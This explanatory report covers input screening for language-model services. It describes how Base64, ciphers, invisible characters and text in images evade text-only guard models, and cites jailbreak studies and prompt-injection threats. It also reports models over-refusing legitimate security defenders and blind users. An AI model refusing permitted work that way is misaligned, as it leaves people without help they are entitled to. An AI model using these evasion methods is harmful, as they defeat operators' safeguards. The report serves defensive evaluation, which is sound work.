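# Screening encoded text and images in language-model services: protection against misuse and the cost to legitimate users

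## How services read and screen encoded text and images

A language-model service is a chat application or programming interface that passes a user's message to a large language model and returns the model's answer. Companies that run these services also use input screening, which means automated checks on what users send before the model answers. Encoded text and images are harder to screen than ordinary sentences. Encoded text is text in another form, such as Base64, hexadecimal or a cipher, that a program or a capable model can turn back into ordinary language. Image inputs are pictures, screenshots and scanned pages, including any words visible in them. People send both for everyday reasons, but both can contain requests that the model can read and the screening software cannot. Whoever sets the screening policy has to weigh the harmful requests that get through against the harmless ones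 that get stopped.

### The path of a message

Applications send text to a language-model service as plain text. They can send an image as a web link, a reference to a stored file or, as OpenAI tells developers, a long Base64 string inside the request. A service can therefore receive encoded data even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

The service next screens the input, usually with a classifier, a machine-learning model that sorts content into categories. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI, contrasts this filtering, which happens when the user sends a request, with safety methods that developers apply during training. A classifier that judges whether an input or an answer is harmful is called a guard model. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes one commercial system. The service checks the input against every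 policy the customer has configured, in parallel to save time. If the guardrail intervenes, the user gets a preset message, the service discards the main model's work, and the customer pays for the check but not for the model.

An input that passes the guard goes to the main model, which can still decline it because developers train models themselves to refuse some requests. A refusal by the model and a block by the guard may look much the same to the user. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated them by counting exact copies of the guard's fixed refusal message. When they sent harmful requests disguised as computer code or formal logic, the guard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 and the model refused another 34 to 44. Without this separation, a results table would have listed all of these refusals as the guard's, although the model produced more than half of them.

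The service then checks the model's answer, in some systems together with the input that led to it. If the answer fails, AWS replaces it with a preset message or masks the sensitive parts. If it passes, AWS delivers it unchanged. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that grade prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity. A prompt above the configured level returns an error. If the service streams its answer, showing words as the model produces them, the filter can cut the answer off midway. According to Microsoft's documentation, a request completes without filtering if the filter is down or too slow, and the developer learns of this only from an error message inside the response.

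OpenAI may also hold back a streamed answer while extra checks run, and if the checks fail, none of the answer appears. The company's help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, says that a notice of such a check does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation.

### What an encoding is

Base64 lets programs send arbitrary data through channels that accept only a limited set of plain characters. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), the Internet standard on the subject, gives the public table of 64 characters that Base64 uses: the capital and small letters, the ten digits, the plus sign and the slash. An encoder takes three bytes of data (24 binary digits), splits them into four groups of six, and looks up each group in the table.

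AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* uses the word "amazon" as a harmless example. In the standard character code, the letters a, m and a are the numbers 97, 109 and 97. In binary, these numbers take up 24 digits, which split into four groups of six with the values 24, 22, 53 and 33. The Base64 table turns these values into Y, W, 1 and h. The letters z, o and n become e, m, 9 and u in the same way, so the whole word becomes YW1hem9u. Anyone with the table can reverse the steps. Hexadecimal encodes four binary digits at a time, so it needs two characters for each letter, and "amazon" becomes 616D617A6F6E.

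These encodings differ from encryption, which uses a secret key to keep a text from anyone who lacks the key, even someone who knows the method. Base64 has no key. Josefsson warns that it hides a password from the eye but provides no "computational confidentiality", and mentions users who revealed their passwords by posting a network log because they believed the encoding protected them. Neither a filter nor a model can read a properly encrypted file, so the model cannot act on its contents. Any software that recognises Base64 can decode it, so screening can miss a request that the model decodes and the filter does not. In AWS's example, a customer has configured a guardrail to block discussion of Amazon's stock. A user might get past it by encoding the company's name in a question about the stock symbol and asking for the answer in Base64 too.

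The simple ciphers in this literature are similar to Base64. ROT13, for instance, moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet and uses no secret key. Unicode, the common catalogue of characters for the world's scripts, includes letters that look alike but have different codes (homoglyphs) and zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. Unlike these ciphers, text with such characters can look normal to a person but quite different from normal text to a program.

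### How a model reads words in a picture

Current multimodal models, which take images as well as text, can read the words in a picture without first extracting them as text. Some software does extract them first, using optical character recognition, and passes the text to the model. OpenAI's recent models cover an image with squares of 32 by 32 pixels. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels requires 1,024 squares, which the service bills as tokens, the units in which a model also takes in text.

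Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for where text in an image enters a language model's processing. In the models they studied, visual features go directly into the language model's layers, either all at the input or at several depths, and the ability to read comes from training on very large amounts of web data. They took photographs of signs, labels and screens, made copies with the text painted out, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed between the two. Then they removed that difference while the model was running. In one model with four billion parameters, reading accuracy fell by as much as 69.6 percentage points, and a similar removal improved its object counting by 4.3 points. In another model, the removal damaged its other abilities as well. All five models were small, and larger ones may process text in images differently.

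A text filter cannot check the words in a picture unless the service makes a transcript of them, because processing the image does not otherwise produce one. The model can also misread the words. OpenAI lists small, rotated and non-Latin text among the things its models may get wrong.

### The filter reads less than the model

Operators have reason to limit how much computing a filter uses, since it runs on every message. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes input and output classifiers that guard against jailbreaks (inputs written to make a model give help that its safeguards are meant to withhold). These classifiers added 23.7% to the computing required, even after Anthropic had trimmed an earlier version. But a filter that uses little computing often can't read forms that the main model reads easily. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) uses the term "decode gap" for cases where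 a filter stops a harmful request in plain language but passes the same request as code, formal logic or text inside an image.

Text-only guard models can miss harmful requests sent as images. Zhang, Guan and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests as ordinary text and then as undisguised pictures of the same words, with a neutral sentence in the text field that pointed to the picture. Two text-only guards, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, blocked 100 and 81 of the requests as text and none as images. A multimodal guard blocked 99 in each form. The test software dropped each image before calling the text-only guards, so they screened only the accompanying text, and they also passed all 200 harmless images in the test. Whether a missed request gets a harmful answer depends on the model behind the guard. One open model, Pixtral 12B, gave harmful answers to 60% of the image requests with no guard,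 59% and 61% with the two text-only guards, and 2% with the multimodal one.

With encoded text, the filter does receive the characters, but it may fail to recover their meaning, or recover it and still return a verdict of "safe". Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to tell these failures apart in the same two text-only guards by measuring whether the guards' internal activity carried the harmful content. For text interleaved with zero-width characters, 7 or 8 prompts in 100 were recovered but still judged safe, a failure that more training on verdicts could help correct. For real ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 prompts in 100, and the measurement could not establish whether either had decoded anything. If they had not, more training on verdicts would not help, and the service would have to decode the text first or use a more capable guard.

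Screening may never be fully reliable. Zhang, Feng and colleagues cite a theoretical result that no filter running significantly faster than the model it protects can separate hostile prompts from harmless ones in every case. They also report that Fairoze and colleagues built on this result to create prompts that defeated four production systems and fourteen open guards.

The gap depends on how capable the main model is. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models of seven to eight billion parameters, and none could read Base64. A service built on such a model takes little risk by letting Base64 through, but that may not be true of a service built on a stronger model.

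### Detecting form and detecting harm

A service that cannot read an input can still detect that it is unusual. For example, a program can easily spot a long run of Base64 characters. Such a program is a detector of form, because it identifies whether the input is encoded. A detector of harm identifies whether the input asks for something dangerous. The two are easy to confuse because they give the same result on a test set of encoded attacks, where every input is both encoded and harmful.

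On ordinary traffic, a detector that looks for encoding flags every legitimate encoded input by design. Better engineering will not change that, because the input really is encoded. AWS lets customers refuse encoded content outright, but notes that product codes, technical documentation and code examples contain similar patterns. Microsoft uses Base64 as a protection: its optional Spotlighting feature converts third-party documents into Base64 before the model reads them, so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's own words. A detector that looks for encoding would flag all of those documents if it were placed after that step.

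Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured the confusion in models rather than filters. They compared how often each model refused harmful requests and harmless ones on matching themes, and called the difference between the two rates the harm gap. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, a gap of 82 points. In look-alike characters, it refused 99% of both, a gap of zero. Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones in look-alike characters, a gap of 61 points. A test with only harmful prompts in these characters would rank Llama slightly ahead of Qwen, although Llama refused the harmless requests just as often as the harmful ones.

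That result may not hold for all encodings, and the characters do not fully explain it. When the text used Unicode's mathematical bold letters instead, the Llama model still had a gap of 18 points. The test prompts also contained a template that announced an encoding, and for two of the four models the template, rather than the characters, caused the damage. Guard models may behave differently. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found little evidence that their two guards reacted to encoded form alone, and the guards mostly let encoded text through.

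### Counting the errors

A screen can make two kinds of error, a false alarm, which is a harmless input that it flags, and a miss, which is a harmful input that it does not flag. The counts below are invented and describe a service that receives 10,000 messages containing encoded text.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 | 9,900 |
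| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that the screen flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. The share of flags that are wrong is much higher, at 198 of 288, or 69%, because harmless messages greatly outnumber harmful ones. A vendor who quotes the first figure and a support team that complains about the second may therefore both be right. A screen that detected only the form of messages would flag all 10,000, so it would miss no harmful ones but have a false-alarm rate of 100%.

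Over-refusal is a broader category than false alarms because it includes every request that the service could have answered safely but declined, whether the guard or the main model declined it. If the main model declined 97 of the harmless messages that passed the screen, the service would have 295 over-refusals in total, about 3% of harmless traffic, but a log of the guard's blocks would include only 198 of them.

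The classifiers in Anthropic's 2025 system cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This is a good result for users as a whole, but an average over all traffic doesn't show how often people who send encoded text were refused, and the rate in that small group could be much higher.

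### Two threats

The harmful inputs described so far come from users who disguise requests for help that the service forbids. Microsoft calls this a user prompt attack. It uses the term document attack when a third party plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else. Document attacks are more commonly known as indirect prompt injection. Steinberg and Gal point out that words inside images can also hijack a model as it browses the web or controls a robot.

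A filter for one threat may do little against the other. In Microsoft's example, a planted instruction tells the model to post on the company blog that its security has been breached. This could be a proper request from an authorised employee, and is an attack because of where it came from. It doesn't mention weapons or violence, so a classifier that looks only for dangerous subjects is unlikely to flag it. The instruction may also arrive after the user's message has passed the input screen, when the model opens a page or calls a tool, so Microsoft scans tool responses as well as user input. A user who uploads a document containing such an instruction is the intended victim, and a service that treats the flag as evidence of misuse would penalise the wrong person.

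## Find out who sends encoded text and images, and why

Besides attackers and their victims, a screen affects people who send encoded text and images for ordinary reasons. To list what a restriction would take away from them, an operator should start from the exact rule, not its purpose. For example, a service might block any unbroken run of 40 or more characters from the Base64 alphabet to stop hidden requests, but this rule would also block many strings that are not Base64.

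The operator then collects harmless messages that match the rule and records, for each kind, what the input is, who sends it, what those people could do instead, and what happens to them if they cannot send it. AWS similarly advises customers to build test sets that include unusual cases from their own field and legitimate content that happens to look encoded.

### Developers' data

Developers paste encoded strings because the software they work on produces them. Many websites keep a user logged in with an access token, a string the browser sends with each request. One common kind begins with a short Base64 header such as eyJhbGciOiJIUzI1NiJ9, which decodes to {"alg":"HS256"} and names the method the site used to sign the token. The next part holds details about the user and often runs well past 40 characters. Web pages can also contain data URIs, which store a small picture or font as Base64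 inside the page's code. A developer who asks why a page looks wrong may unknowingly paste an icon encoded as thousands of characters.

Hashes also match the rule. A hash is a fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and the common SHA-256 type has 64 hexadecimal digits. Base64 also uses all of these digits, so a detector that checks only the characters cannot tell a hash from Base64 text. Nobody can turn a genuine hash back into the file, so it cannot carry a request for a model to decode. Git, which most developers use to track code changes, usually labels each saved version with a 40-digit hash, and a log of recent changes may contain dozens.

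Developers can often work around a block. They can delete an unrelated encoded icon, and they should remove live tokens anyway, because whoever holds one may be able to get into the account. Deleting the string doesn't help when the string itself is the problem, as with an expired token or a hash that fails to match. A developer can decode the token on their own machine and paste the result, but comparing two hashes requires both in full.

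### Malware analysis and the Scale study

Security analysts depend more heavily on encoded input. Attackers often encode the commands in a malicious script to hide them from antivirus software, so an analyst has to examine the encoded part to learn what the script did. Offline tools can decode it, but the analyst may also want the model to explain the decoded commands, which look more dangerous than the encoded string.

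In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI company Scale measured how often models refuse to help people defend computer systems. They used 2,390 prompts from defenders in a US competition where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Across three models, the overall refusal rate was 12.2%, rising to 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening (securing a computer's settings). The models refused no questions about analysing logs.

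Prompts with attack vocabulary, such as "exploit", "payload" or "obfuscate", were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. Telling the model that the work was authorised did not help. Prompts with phrases such as "blue team", the usual name for the defending side, were refused 21.8% of the time, and the rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers rewrote them without those phrases.

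The text of the requests triggered these refusals, not encoding. The study did not compare encoded requests with plain ones, so it cannot show how a block on Base64 would affect defenders. The models seem to have refused requests that were close in meaning to harmful ones, rather than requests that contained particular words. When the researchers tried to predict refusals from the attack words and claims of authorisation alone, they scored 0.572, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. With a numerical representation of the whole prompt, they scored 0.827.

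The 12.2% figure probably overstates the rate of flat refusals. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) calls them "outright" refusals, but its figure also includes deflections and vague answers. The software that counted refusals found them in 50% of a sample of 200 answers, while human raters found them in 35%. All three models date from 2024. The differences between tasks are more useful for setting policy than the overall rate.

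A human analyst can rephrase or decode the string and try again. Campbell and colleagues point out that an automated defence agent may be unable to do this, and could leave a system exposed while reporting the job as complete.

### Biological sequences, puzzles and teaching

Biologists write DNA as long strings of A, C, G and T, and sequence files usually break them into lines of 60 to 80 letters. All four letters are in the Base64 table, so every full line would match the 40-character rule. Protein sequences, which use twenty letters, would match it too. Some sequences may be dangerous in themselves, but a detector that checks only the form of the text can't identify them.

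Researchers can identify a sequence with free databases and search tools, so a block would not stop most of their work. It would remove the plain-language explanation, which probably matters more to students and to people reading about their own genetic test than to specialists.

People have long played games with ciphers. In geocaching, a treasure hunt that uses satellite navigation, hints are written in ROT13 so that players don't read them by accident. Teachers set simple ciphers in mathematics, history and computing lessons, and security students decode strings in practice competitions. Free decoders handle all the common schemes, so blocking these inputs does little harm beyond annoying users. It would do more harm to a computing teacher who wants the model to explain each step of a Base64 conversion.

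### Invisible characters in ordinary text

Zero-width characters are a different case, because many people type them without thinking of them as special. In Persian, most letters in a word join up. The zero-width non-joiner tells the display software to keep two letters apart, and writers place it between many words and their endings. The zero-width joiner does the opposite, and it also combines several emoji into one picture. A service that strips both characters from its input changes the text like this:

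| Text | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Persian for "a letter" (the kind one posts) | نامه‌ای | نامهای |
| Persian for "names of" | نام‌های | نامهای |
| Emoji of a woman astronaut | 👩‍🚀 | 👩🚀 |

The two Persian words have the same six letters in the same order and differ only in the position of the non-joiner. Removing it makes them identical, so the model has to infer the intended word from the rest of the sentence. Removing the joiner from the astronaut emoji splits it into two emoji, a woman and a rocket.

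Several scripts of South Asia use both characters to control whether neighbouring consonants merge into a combined letter. In Sinhala, the standard spelling of "Sri" in the name of Sri Lanka contains a joiner. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales need another set of invisible characters, called tags. A rule against look-alike letters can do similar damage, since many of these are the normal letters of Russian or Greek, and replacing them with Latin ones garbles the text. (Screens for encoded text can raise false alarms on non-Latin scripts in other ways too.)

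Users have no substitute for these characters, because they are part of correct spelling. Removing them is also harder to notice than blocking the request, because the user gets a slightly worse answer instead of an error message, and an operator who tests the rule in English will see nothing wrong.

### What people upload as images

In *From Images to Tasks*, Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026) studied 42,617 conversations in which people uploaded images to Microsoft's Copilot assistant in August and September 2024. To protect privacy, they worked from short automatic summaries and did not look at the images. The sample excludes business and school accounts, so it probably understates office work.

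Recognising objects and scenes was the largest category, with 12,095 sessions. Reading text out of an image came third with 7,136, close behind questions requiring background knowledge. Data analysis, including charts and tables, had 1,510 sessions, and writing or fixing code had 1,328. The ten categories add up to 36,772 rather than 42,617, so they are more reliable as a ranking than as exact shares. The tasks include extracting names from a scanned list, translating a menu and comparing sales in two graphs. About 74% of sessions needed more than one ability, typically reading the image and then reasoning or writing about it. When a service blocks the image, the user therefore also loses the translation or report they wanted.

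Many people send screenshots of things they could have sent as text. Ye and colleagues found that users often upload images of code, web-page markup and spreadsheets, and suggest that they do this to avoid retyping the material and losing its layout. Two annotators checked 200 sessions and judged that, on average, 30% could not reasonably be done from text alone. The other 70% could in principle be done from text, but the extra work might range from a few seconds to copy some lines of code to perhaps an afternoon to retype a scanned contract.

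People who attach images may already get more refusals than others. In one model tested in *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), attaching an image raised the refusal rate by 20 percentage points, although the text stayed the same. The model refused twenty prompts that it had answered without the image, and answered none that it had refused. The extra refusals hurt legitimate users only if the requests were harmless, so an operator should repeat the comparison with harmless requests before adding an image screen.

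### Blind and low-vision users

The estimate of 30% assumes someone who can see and describe the image. Blind people often send a photograph because they cannot see it to describe it. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) reports growing use of models to describe images, answer questions about them and recognise Braille.

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks in late 2024 (*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, 2026). They built a phone app on OpenAI's GPT-4o and added no restrictions of their own. Participants photographed medicine labels, post, food packaging and hotel doors. Eight used the app to describe a computer screen when their screen reader, the software that reads a display aloud, had failed.

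Participants asked 549 questions that the photographs contained enough information to answer. The model declined 59 of these (10.8%). It declined 28 of the 156 questions about reading text or graphics (17.9%), mostly because it treated the content as sensitive. It was also inconsistent, reading out one participant's letter about his salary in full but refusing to read similar details on another's post. One participant accidentally got past a refusal by misspelling his question.

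Refusals of this kind can reduce the privacy they are meant to protect. A blind person who cannot get an app to read a bank letter may have to show it to a neighbour. About one diary entry in six (91 of 551) contained sensitive material such as medical or financial details, so a filter that blocks all such material would often fail these users.

On text and graphics, 34.6% of GPT-4o's responses contained false information, including wrong medicine doses. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues observed that it answered confidently even when the text was unreadable. For a blurred label, it would have been safer to decline and ask for another photograph. The study is small, all its participants had experience with such apps, and GPT-4o is no longer a current model, so the rates can't be used to estimate how newer services behave, but they are a reason to test those services.

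Blind users can't follow the usual advice to describe a blocked image in words. Models already make a similar mistake. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), ChatGPT told a blind participant that they might have to check a sign or ask someone nearby. Blind users in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) received directions such as "click the green button" even after explaining that they were blind. A message about a blocked image should suggest something the user can do without seeing the image.

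For a time in 2023, OpenAI stopped Be My AI, a service that used GPT-4 to describe images for blind people, from describing faces because of concerns about privacy and bias. By the time of the diary study, GPT-4o still declined most requests to describe people, but not consistently. It refused to answer one participant's questions about gender and eye colour, but described two others' appearance to them.

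### What accessibility law requires

The law gives operators a reason to take these refusals seriously, but it doesn't specify which images a model must describe. Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required companies to make a list of consumer products and services, including online shopping, banking and e-books, accessible to people with disabilities. The list does not include chatbots, but the Act may cover one that a bank uses to serve its customers.

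The Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable changes to policies that shut disabled people out, unless a change would fundamentally alter the service. US courts have disagreed about whether this covers businesses that exist only online. The main technical standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, requires publishers to provide text alternatives for their own images, but does not cover a letter that a blind person photographs at home. An operator should therefore get legal advice on its own product before it blocks images for all users.

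### How common these inputs are

Published figures show that image uploads are common, but not what share of messages contain one. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals ChatGPT’s most popular features* reports an OpenAI list of six ways people use ChatGPT worldwide. The list ranks uploading an image first, ahead of searching the web, but gives no percentages.

*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports request counts from Alibaba's cloud service. One model that takes images and text received 28 million requests in a month, and one text model received 2.1 billion. The researchers selected 12 models from a platform that hosts more than 200 foundation models and thousands of customised ones, so the ratio of these two counts, about 1.3%, is not the share of traffic with images.

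The share of chatbots that accept images can be mistaken for the share of messages that contain them. *EduWild* (2026) studied chatbots that teachers configured for their classes. It found that 9.7% of all the chatbots accepted images, as did 20% of those that teachers had put into use. The second figure represents only seven chatbots, and neither measures how often students sent images. The Copilot study doesn't give an overall share of conversations with images either, because the researchers selected only those conversations.

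None of these sources gives a count of encoded strings, so an operator has to count them in its own logs. Images are easy to count because they arrive in a separate part of the request. The count of encoded text depends on the pattern the operator searches for, and the 40-character rule would also match hashes and DNA sequences. Counting users as well as messages is useful because a few security teams may send most of the encoded strings.

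### A template inventory

The entries below are initial judgements for a general-purpose service. An operator should replace them with what its own users report and add the number of people affected to each row.

| Input | Users | Substitute available | Harm if blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access tokens and data URIs | Web developers | Delete the string, or decode it locally and paste the result | Low: a few minutes' delay |
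| Hashes and logs | Developers, system administrators | Remove hashes by hand; impractical for long logs | Moderate: slower fault-finding |
| Encoded parts of suspected malware | Security analysts, automated defence agents | Offline decoders, without the model's explanation | High during an attack |
| DNA and protein sequences | Biologists, students, patients | Specialist databases and search tools | Low for specialists, moderate for others |
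| Ciphers and puzzles | Teachers, students, players | Free decoders | Low |
| Joining characters | Writers of Persian, Sinhala and other languages; anyone who uses emoji | None | High: altered words, often without the user's knowledge |
| Scanned documents | Office workers, people dealing with official letters | Text-recognition software or retyping | Moderate: rises with length |
| Screenshots of code and tables | Developers, students, office workers | Copy the text, if the program allows it | Low to moderate |
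| Charts and diagrams | Analysts, students | The underlying data, if the user has it | Moderate |
| Photographs of labels, post and surroundings | Blind and low-vision people | A sighted helper, with a loss of privacy and independence | High: may involve medicines, money or safety |

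## Find out what each kind of input exposes

An inventory of legitimate uses shows what users would lose under a restriction. For each kind of input in the inventory, an operator also needs to know whether harmful requests in that form pass the guard, and how the main model responds to those that do. Published tests suggest where to look for weaknesses, but results depend on the guard and the model, so the operator has to test its own combination.

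To test a form of input, an operator should first send harmless text in that form to a test copy of the service, to find out whether the main model can read it. If the model can't, the form exposes little until the operator changes the model. If the model can read it, the operator can take 100 harmful requests from a public set that defence researchers use, such as HarmBench, convert them to the same form and send them to the test copy.

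If the main model can read a form of input, the operator needs four figures for that form: how many harmful requests the guard blocks, how many harmless ones it blocks, and how often the main model gives a harmful answer with and without the guard. Some of the answers will be dangerous in themselves, so few people should see them. Zhang, Guan and colleagues published their verdict on every prompt but give the harmful answers only to researchers who ask.

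### The same requests as text and as pictures

Their comparison of the same 100 requests as typed text and as pictures is worth copying because only the input format changes. Before the run, they checked that the image half contained 100 pictures with the same neutral sentence beside each one, so no harmful words had slipped into the text field. Neither half used a cipher or any other disguise, so encoding could not explain a miss.

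The text-only guards missed every harmful picture, which might suggest that they are bad at judging images. To test this, the researchers repeated the comparison with 100 ordinary harmless requests and 100 harmless requests that other researchers had selected because they sound harmful.

| Guard | Form | Harmful, blocked | Harmless but harmful-sounding, blocked | Ordinary harmless, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
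| WildGuard (text-only) | Text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard (text-only) | Picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (text-only) | Text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 (text-only) | Picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (multimodal) | Text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (multimodal) | Picture | 99 | 81 | 11 |

The text-only guards gave the same verdict on all 300 pictures. Zhang, Guan and colleagues call this blindness rather than inaccuracy, because no picture ever reached the guards. An inaccurate guard still reacts to what it receives, so it blocks some kinds of request more often than others. They score each guard by subtracting the percentage of harmless requests it blocks from the percentage of harmful requests it blocks. When the harmless requests are ordinary ones, WildGuard scores 87 points on text and zero on pictures.

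An inaccurate guard needs a different repair from one that cannot read images. An operator can make an inaccurate guard stricter or train it on more examples. Doing the same to a guard that cannot read images would leave the images unscreened and could add false alarms on text. The service has to use a multimodal guard or give the text guard a transcript of the image.

GuardReasoner-VL blocked only 11 of the 100 ordinary harmless images, so it was not simply blocking every image. Its false-alarm rate was much higher on the harmful-sounding set, in both forms, but that set is a worst case and does not predict the rate on ordinary traffic.

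The researchers could tell that the guards were blind to images because they ran the guards themselves and knew that neither had an image input. A customer who buys a guard as a service sees only its verdicts, and so cannot distinguish a guard that never receives images from one that receives them but never acts on them. A vendor might also extract the text from images before running a text-only guard, so that the guard still receives that text. The operator should ask which parts of a request the guard receives, and run the test whatever the answer.

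### From a gap to harmful answers

A guard that cannot read an input can let harmful requests through, but they do harm only when the main model answers them. Zhang, Guan and colleagues placed the same guards in front of two open models, InternVL3 8B and Pixtral 12B, and recorded the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

| Main model | Guard | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
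| InternVL3 8B | None | 5 | 8 |
| InternVL3 8B | WildGuard | 0 | 7 |
| InternVL3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 5 | 9 |
| InternVL3 8B | GuardReasoner-VL | 0 | 0 |
| Pixtral 12B | None | 45 | 60 |
| Pixtral 12B | WildGuard | 0 | 59 |
| Pixtral 12B | Llama Guard 3 | 9 | 61 |
| Pixtral 12B | GuardReasoner-VL | 1 | 2 |

With no guard, InternVL3 refused 96 of the typed requests and 75 of the pictures, so the text-only guards' inability to read pictures made almost no difference to the answers. Pixtral refused only 14 of 100 without a guard. WildGuard's verdicts were the same for both models, but with Pixtral it stopped every harmful answer to typed requests and almost none to pictures.

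The rate of harmful answers is the share of requests that pass the guard times the share of those that the model answers harmfully. For pictures sent to Pixtral through WildGuard, that is 100% times 59%. GuardReasoner-VL let 2 of the 100 pictures through, and Pixtral answered both harmfully, which gives 2%. An operator that records only the final rate can't tell which factor is keeping it low. A third model in the study, Qwen3-VL 8B, gave harmful answers to only 3% of typed requests and 6% of pictures with no guard. A team that tested WildGuard only with this model, and looked only at the answers, could have missed that the guard let every picture through until it switched to a model that answers harmfully more often.

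Counting blocks alone can overstate a guard's protection, because the guard may block requests that would not have received a harmful answer anyway. When the researchers disguised requests as computer code, WildGuard blocked 28 of 100 for both Pixtral and InternVL3. Harmful answers fell by 16 percentage points on Pixtral, from 60% to 44%, and by 9 points on InternVL3, from 57% to 48%. The InternVL3 drop is small enough that it could be due to chance.

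Block counts are exact, but the counts of harmful answers and refusals are less certain because another model judged them. InternVL3 received the same pictures with WildGuard in front of it as with no guard, yet 91 answers were counted as refusals with WildGuard and 75 without. When three other models re-judged a set of stored answers from the study, they ranked the conditions the same way for safety, but their harmful-answer rates differed by a factor of two to four. Repeating a test on another day changed the rate by up to 10 points. Even zero harmful answers in 100 tries is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. An operator should therefore use one judge for every condition, run the conditions close together, and put little weight on small differences.

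### Whether newer models are safer with images

Some open models from 2023 became less safe when researchers moved a harmful request from text into an image. Zhang, Guan and colleagues suggest that developers have since largely fixed this weakness in leading commercial models, and that an image may now even make these models more cautious. This interpretation fits their data, but they did not test it directly. If it is right, it would matter less whether the guard in front of a recent model can read images.

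The data come from four commercial models with no added defence. Attaching an image of the request had effects ranging from a 13-point drop in the rate of harmful answers to a 4-point rise. The researchers had rewritten the requests as mathematics or formal logic, and each request also stayed in the text field, so the image was only a second copy. The data therefore show that adding a picture did little to weaken these models, but not what happens when the words appear only in the picture. In the experiment that moved the words into the picture, Pixtral's rate of harmful answers rose from 45% to 60%. Pixtral is a small open model, so this doesn't refute a claim about commercial models, but it is a reason not to extend the claim to every model in use.

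Other research is divided. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of multilingual models that read images, found that attacks succeeded 47.18% of the time when the text carried the harm and 32.25% when the image did. That fits the suggestion, but the benchmark does not isolate the effect of moving the same words between text and image. Its image category also includes pictures without words, and a model may miss what such a picture implies rather than recognise the harm and decline. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to images.

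Commercial models also change without notice. Earlier in 2026, Zhang, Guan and colleagues found the models measurably safer when encoded requests were sent as images, but by August that advantage had disappeared. An operator that relies on its model to handle such images safely needs to test it directly and regularly.

### What disguise costs the attacker

Encoding may make an attack less useful to the attacker, because a model that has to decode a question, and perhaps disguise its answer, may answer less well. Anthropic measured this in a 2026 follow-up to its classifier paper, using two attacks of a kind that had got past its earlier classifiers. Both broke a request into fragments and made the model obscure its reply. The researchers tested them on GPQA Diamond, a set of harmless but very hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack,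 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Opus 4 kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the more damaging attack and about half under the milder one. Someone who used the more damaging attack to get help with a difficult chemical problem would receive mostly wrong answers and might not be able to tell which were right. Anthropic still found the difference between the two results worrying, because it suggests that attackers could design disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

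Newer models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, on five Claude models. They used five sets of harmless science questions, mostly in biology, and kept each jailbreak's best result from ten ways of asking, as a persistent attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%. The two GPQA results for Opus 4, also as shares of normal accuracy, are losses of 56% and 34%, although the attacks were not the same.

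Much of the improvement comes from better decoding. In transcripts of the GPQA questions, Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Upgrading the main model may therefore create a risk from inputs that were safe to ignore under the old one, even if the filter stays the same.

The loss from disguise also hinders an attacker who needs a complicated plan more than one who needs a fact. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which demands long reasoning, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary trial on a longer task that the model carried out in steps, the average loss was 40%.

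Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the same jailbreaks could get past Anthropic's current classifier, using 25 harmful biology prompts. The classifier stopped most of the jailbreaks almost every time. One elaborate cipher got through in 52% to 92% of attempts, depending on the model, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. An automated attack got through in 92% to 100% of attempts and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. It adds text that misleads the classifier but leaves the question readable, so the model has nothing to decode.

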